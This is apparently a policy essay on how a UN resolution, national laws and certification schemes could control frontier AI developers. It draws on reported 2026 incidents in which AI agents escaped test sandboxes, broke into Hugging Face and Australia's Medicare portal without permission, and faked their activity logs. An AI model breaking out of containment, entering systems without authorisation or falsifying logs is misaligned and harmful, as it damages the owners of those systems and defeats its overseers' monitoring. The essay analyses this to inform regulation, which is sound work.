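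The duty to protect weights makes no sense for a company that intends to publish them. The Council would have to decide whether to ban open-weight release above the threshold, allow it after stricter tests, or exempt it. Existing export law is little help. The EU's control list, for example, generally exempts technology and software that are in the public domain. If model weights were on such a list, a company might need a licence to email them to one foreign customer but not to publish them.

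Tests before release are also less informative for open-weight models. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about weapons, but anyone with the weights can retrain it to answer them. Retraining takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original, so whoever does it stays far below any licensing threshold. In guidelines published in 2025, the European Commission suggested treating someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original's training computing.

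A ban on open-weight release would be the simplest rule, but it would probably fail because many countries that cannot train frontier models depend on open ones, and China's developers lead in making them. Resolution 1540 also affirms that non-proliferation should not hamper technological cooperation for peaceful purposes. A better rule would require developers to attack their own safeguards before release, as a hostile user would, and to withhold the weights only if the model gave real help with weapons once its safeguards were stripped. British MPs also want stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. The testing rule would still not cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

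### An agent in a foreign government's system

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs a real case from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government health body, it turned to the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of evaluation and training runs. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the event.

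The reporting duty would have applied, and the United States would have had to enforce it. With 15 days to report after discovering the intrusion, OpenAI would have had until 27 August at the latest, two weeks before it wrote to Australia. OpenAI could not have met a deadline that ran from the date of the intrusion, because it apparently did not know about the intrusion until its review.

OpenAI sent the email to an address for tips from the public, where staff noticed it a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it. So the resolution would also have to require every state to name an office to receive such reports and to staff it properly.

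Whether this was a "serious incident" is less clear. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. California's definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it might well exclude the case. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found that the portal's own code sent visitors to an entry point with no login, and quoted a former head of Britain's cyber security centre who doubted that this was a hack in the usual sense. OpenAI's email to the agency is stronger evidence of an intrusion. In it, OpenAI said the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, and had used it to read internal files and create a small test file.

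At the Council in September, Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman wanted a system to classify them as well.

The larger problem is that none of the five duties forbids the intrusion. The ban covers help with weapons, and the other duties concern training, weights, tests and reports. The draft would need a sixth duty, to prevent agents from entering systems without permission. A breach would have to depend on whether the company had taken reasonable care, rather than on its intent, because OpenAI maintains that its models took actions it did not intend.

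Australia is considering something similar. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that quotes the government's release, describes options for a "failure to prevent" offence. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, also recommends that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November but has not created a reporting duty or set a start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI has apologised and set up an Australian task force.

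### How AI models differ from weapons

Resolution 1540 keeps weapons from people who have no lawful authority to hold them, but few governments want to keep AI from companies such as OpenAI or Moonshot. If the Council copied paragraph 2 and told states to stop "non-State actors" from developing frontier AI, a state could comply by authorising every developer on its territory. The rule would then restrict developers only as much as the state's own licensing did. Paragraph 3 is the better model, because it requires controls on sensitive items whoever holds them, including lawful businesses.

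Copying is a harder problem. An inspector can detect missing uranium by comparing what entered a plant with what left and what remains. But a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer's inventory still looks complete. Nicolini similarly writes that states cannot physically secure AI models as they do fissile material.

Weapons-style controls are hard to apply to AI models that are already public, but somewhat easier to apply to closed ones. A closed model's weights sit on a limited number of servers, in files large enough that a developer can watch for unusual transfers. Training also requires chips, which are physical goods. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agreement on advanced chips, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, along with national rules tied to computing power. The national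 rules would start with risk assessments before large training runs and later add data-centre audits. These controls would work best on training. Running a finished model takes far less computing power, so a group that obtained the weights would be much harder to stop by restricting chips.

States also have no shared list of what to control in AI. Export officials can consult lists of centrifuge parts and toxins that specialists have refined for decades, whereas national AI rules define the models they cover differently. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council on 24 November that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wanted them to use the UN's Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel for this, so he was not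 asking the Council to write the list.

For companies, the most important difference is that an AI model's dangerous ability is part of the product. A pump manufacturer can refuse one suspicious order and keep selling pumps. The knowledge of virology that makes a model useful to a vaccine laboratory also makes it useful to a terrorist, and the two may ask it the same question. Developers can train a model to refuse, filter its answers or reserve the most sensitive help for customers whose identity they have checked. Each method will turn away some legitimate scientists. Under a vague order with heavy penalties, a developer would be tempted to block most questions about biology, much as banks closed the accounts of honest charities.

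### Banning only help with biological weapons

Dario Amodei proposed to the Council a narrow ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which would avoid several of these problems. The ban could omit licensing and thresholds, and it would apply equally to open and closed models of any size.

A version of resolution 1540 rewritten for AI models would mainly add a duty on developers to check whether a model gives an untrained person substantially more help than public sources do and, if it does, to block that help. Researchers can measure this by giving similar tasks to two groups of beginners, one with the model and one with only internet search, and comparing their results.

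Punzi reports that OpenAI's safety framework of late 2023 rated the risk of AI help with weapons of mass destruction as low, meaning its models offered little more help than a search engine. By the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had added special safeguards to new models because they could not rule out meaningful help with biological weapons.

Testing makes a universal rule difficult, because most states could pass the law but would have to trust someone else's judgement of whether a model complied. A good test needs people who know how to make a biological weapon, and only a few governments have them. The test's questions and answers are also too dangerous to publish. Amodei also asked the Council for evaluation and verification systems through which states could assess frontier models, and a ban would need similar systems.

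A narrow ban would help with an unreleased model only if the duty to check began before internal use. The ban would have done nothing about the Australian portal, but it might still be worth having because a biological attack could kill far more people than any intrusion so far.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose jurisdictional certification, a different way to make states control their developers. States would set up an International AI Organization to write minimum standards. The organization would check whether each country had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them, much as the Financial Action Task Force does for banking. It would certify countries and leave the companies to national regulators.

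Certified countries would penalize uncertified ones through trade. They would ban imports of products whose supply chains involved AI from an uncertified country, and they could refuse to sell that country advanced chips. A developer in a country with no testing law would lose its customers in every certified market, although nobody had ordered it to do anything. It would have a good reason to ask its own government for a stricter law.

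Aviation works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for licensing aircraft and crews but issues no licences itself. China's aviation law recognises another country's certificates if that country's requirements meet the international minimum.

This design addresses some weaknesses of a Council resolution. Foreign inspectors would not need to enter a developer's offices, which should matter to governments that fear losing industrial secrets. Countries with few specialists could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. A core group of states could start without the rest, so no permanent member could veto the scheme. States could also make adopting the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Governments usually need political will to punish a country that breaks an agreement, but here punishment would be the default and they would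 need political will to stop it.

Open-weight models would be a problem here too. If a French company built a product on a model downloaded from an uncertified country, an importer would have to work out whether the product was allowed, and the company might not say which model it used. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control at a border than physical goods, and that export controls would have to evolve.

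They also warn that if a key state left, others might follow and the regime might not survive. The United States is the obvious concern, since its companies make many of the best models and design most of the advanced chips. If the United States stayed out, certified countries would have to ban American AI or exempt it, and most would probably exempt it.

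## Can governments control the AI developers on their territory?

A Council resolution, Singapore's convention and a certification scheme would all depend on the few governments that host AI developers, because normally only a host state can send inspectors into a developer's offices or take its managers to court. To control a developer, a host state needs legal power over it, enough information to know when to use that power, and the will to do so. The AI incidents of 2026 tested all three, mostly in the United States.

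### What the law requires so far

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework that sets out how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously hurt, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

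New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, from the New York State Senate, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without registering. Developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, by default every three months. California imposes the same duty, according to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page from Cal OES, the state's emergency office. Both states therefore partly address the problem of models that developers never release.

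Neither law sets a safety standard that models must meet. Each company writes its own framework, and New York can fine a large developer that breaks its own promises. A developer that promises more can therefore be fined for more. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first of the three laws to require third-party audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. Large developers will need these audits every year from 2028.

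New York's fines are small for companies of this size. The legislature first set them at up to $10 million, and $30 million for later violations, then cut both figures by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had taken in about $10 billion in the third quarter. That quarter had 92 days, or 132,480 minutes, so OpenAI earned roughly $75,000 a minute:

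$1,000,000 ÷ $75,000 per minute ≈ 13 minutes

The maximum fine for a first violation therefore equals about 13 minutes of revenue, and the $3 million maximum for a later one equals about 40 minutes. The fines alone would hardly affect a company's decision about when to release a model, though it might still want to avoid the publicity.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (about 11 days' revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to withdraw a model from the European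 market. The Act applies to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU, but it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which could make it hard to apply to an agent that escapes during a test.

China's main rules for chatbots and similar services date from August 2023. A company that offers the Chinese public a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules mostly cover content, and they don't apply to a model the company uses only in-house. But Chinese regulators' general powers are much stronger. In 2021 they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi, days after it listed its shares in New York, and a year later they fined it about $1.2 billion over its handling of data.

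In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use one through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The newsletter ChinaTalk reported that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

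The commerce ministry listed preventing misuse among the draft's aims, and a licensing step could let officials stop a dangerous open-weight model before publication. But the draft regulates where a technology goes, so it would not require a developer to isolate its agents properly during a test in Beijing.

### An attack below the threshold

In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and California had the country's first law on frontier AI, but the law didn't require OpenAI to report the attack to the state. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the emergency office said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the news site Mission Local.

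One reason is that a break-in at one software company falls far short of the harm California's law requires. The law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. New York's text, which closely follows California's, defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage.

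The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, unless this happens during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The exception makes some sense, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and a state office would learn little from a report every time a model deceived its developer in a test.

It is debatable whether the exception covers the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception, but its agents faked parts of their activity logs, according to a report by the research non-profit METR. That report came out in late August, after the hearing, so the official may not have known about the faked logs. In any case, the deception would count only if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A simpler rule would require developers to report any unauthorised entry into someone else's system, whatever they were testing.

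The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 23 July, has a similar gap. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down a powerful model, but it would require reports only of events outside structured testing, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The bill's sponsors nonetheless cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for it.

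OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). California relies on recommendations to its legislature to change the law's definitions, while New York lets its regulator write rules that shape how its law works in practice (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). California's definitions may therefore be slow to change. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

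### Suing under older laws

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under laws that were not written for AI. He accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a whole community shares. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

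*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found. OpenAI also says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack.

The financial penalty is hard to predict because it depends on how the court counts violations. Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation from each of two OpenAI entities, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents in the complaint as one violation, the total would be $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2), or about five minutes of OpenAI's revenue. But courts can count each misleading message as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million, calculated that way,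 against Johnson & Johnson in a case about medical implants.

Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. A court order could matter much more than the penalties, since a judge can punish the company for ignoring it. If Bonta wins, California will have imposed a safety duty on a frontier developer without a special AI law or an instruction from the Security Council.

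The case also supports an argument for transparency laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Prosecutors can compare a company's published promises with its conduct, but only if they can find out what the company did. Bonta's complaint relies partly on the claim that OpenAI's promises were deceptive.

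Developers can also challenge laws in court, so a state's power over them depends partly on which laws judges leave in place. The National Law Review reported that Elon Musk's xAI sued at the end of 2025 to stop California from enforcing another law against it, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data.

### Who found the intrusions

Hugging Face discovered the July attack itself. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. So for five days law enforcement had a report of an unknown attacker, while the evidence identifying the attacker was on a company's servers in the same country.

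Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim, with its own AI tools to help analyse the attack. Australia learned of the intrusion into its Medicare statistics portal only from OpenAI's email. If OpenAI had not reviewed its old records, or had kept quiet about what it found, Australia would probably still not know.

The other cases became public in different ways. On 30 July Anthropic reported that its models had reached the systems of three organisations during tests, according to the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, and it later added a fourth case. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had broken into another company during testing. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, which The Indian Express called the first known breakout by Google's AI. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had been involved in a May incident at RubyGems,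 a site where programmers share code, as Stanciuc reported. Reuters journalists connected OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website, also in May.

In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed failures to contain their models, but that Meta, Google and others might also have had failures. Within about two months, it emerged that Meta and Google had. Chinese developers had disclosed none when KQED wrote, and it is hard to say whether they had fewer accidents or weaker reasons to admit them.

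Voluntary disclosure also let the company decide what outsiders could examine. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate the Hugging Face attack, but only for an 18-day period, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI but got little.

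California got more information from OpenAI. It announced a formal investigation in September and served the company with a subpoena at the end of the month (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to Xinhua, Attorney General Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to his investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests, but had told the public about only 27 of these cases.

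These are allegations, and the two figures may use different definitions of an incident. But if they are roughly right, the public knew of a third of the cases. California filed its suit about seven weeks after the subpoena, so a determined government can learn a lot fairly quickly once it knows what to ask about. Discovering that there is something to investigate is harder. California started because Hugging Face had caught the intruders and OpenAI had come forward.

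A host state can also benefit from not knowing about harm caused by its AI developers. Under the disputed duty of due diligence, a state must act on harm from its territory that it knows about, so requiring few reports limits what a government is obliged to act on. A Council order that only repeated California's reporting threshold would leave this incentive in place.

### What Australia could do

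The incident reports that American states collect would not automatically reach the country an AI agent had entered. New York's office may share a report with other governmental entities but does not have to, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The reporting law does not specify whether "governmental entities" includes foreign governments, and it gives foreign governments no right to be told.

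Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, therefore had to complain to the company. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach and told Sam Altman he was disappointed (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The breach may also have affected three other government systems (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*).

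Information Age found messages in which Australian government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach of government computers before they were ready. OpenAI controlled both the evidence and the timing of the announcement. Australia has since set up a taskforce and plans an AI safety law for 2027. Its existing criminal and privacy laws may also apply to such an intrusion, as Sparke Helmore discusses, but most of the staff, logs and servers that a prosecutor would need are in the United States.

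### Pressure without a safety aim

The US government has shown that it can put heavy pressure on an AI developer. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic, which supplied it with AI models, allow the military to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit.

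The Pentagon made a serious argument that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how its armed forces use a lawful product. But the government was pressing Anthropic to remove restrictions that the company considered safeguards, so the dispute is evidence that the government has power over developers and is determined to use it, not that it wants to make AI safer. That power also had limits. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, though in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

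The US federal government has mostly asked AI developers to cooperate voluntarily on safety. Trump signed an order inviting companies to submit powerful models for government cybersecurity tests before release, according to an article summarised by the Australian member of parliament Kate Chaney (2026). The federal government has also opposed state laws on frontier AI out of concern about overregulation, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

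U.S. states have been more willing to act than the federal government. Before California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, at least eight states had sued the company over harm its chatbot allegedly did to users. State laws may also affect developers elsewhere, since many will probably follow the strictest common standard wherever they are, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center at George Washington University argues. The split between the states and the federal government is awkward for anyone who wants to work through the Security Council, because the federal government, not California, casts the American vote there, and it opposes the kind of law a resolution would require.

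China's government is willing to control its technology companies, but it has mainly targeted political content, data and, in the draft export rules, the spread of Chinese technology abroad. Some of these controls could also serve safety. For example, a security assessment before launch could include testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons. In November, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. If those standards apply to internal testing, they will go further than anything now in force in the United States.

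In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data and an age check. The order concerned privacy, but the case shows that a government can make a foreign developer change its product if the developer wants customers in that country.

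### Two host states and everyone else

In 2024, institutions based in the United States produced 40 notable AI models, those in China 15 and those in Europe three, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. Computing power is even more concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) studied 500 large AI computing systems and found that the United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China 15%. The dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total, so the exact shares are uncertain. Companies owned about 80% of the computing power in the dataset, up from 40% in 2019. Researchers at the University of Oxford found that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI in 2025.

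People draw opposite conclusions from such figures. Optimists think control should be easy because frontier developers, unlike Khan's scattered suppliers, are easy to find. They are large, famous companies with thousands of staff and buildings that use as much electricity as a city. KPMG notes that only a few companies currently meet the thresholds in the American state laws, so a single well-staffed office could know all of them.

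The concentration of AI development in a few companies makes them easy to find and inspect, but it doesn't give the host state any more reason to inspect them. It also makes each company more valuable to that state. A government that considers its lead in AI a source of national power will hesitate to slow down the three or four firms responsible for it, and it may depend on them for its own software. The companies also have the money to fight in court for years.

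On a pessimistic reading, every other country depends on decisions made in Washington and Beijing. Clément Delangue described this to the Council in September as an asymmetry "between a few countries and the rest of the world", according to Xinhua. He also proposed mandatory sharing of agents' records, which would at least let a victim investigate an attack without the attacker's permission.

Market access reduces this dependence, but more for some countries than for others. The EU has about 450 million people and can threaten a fine worth 11 days of a company's global revenue. Italy could get OpenAI to respond within a month. A small or poor country that made the same demands might lose the service. Even the EU would probably need American help to find out why OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website.

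Defence against AI attacks can depend on the same companies. In June 2026 Australia gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, through a programme that includes organisations in energy, water and health care. Participants can use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems before an attacker does. They have access because Anthropic chose to include them, and Anthropic could withdraw it.
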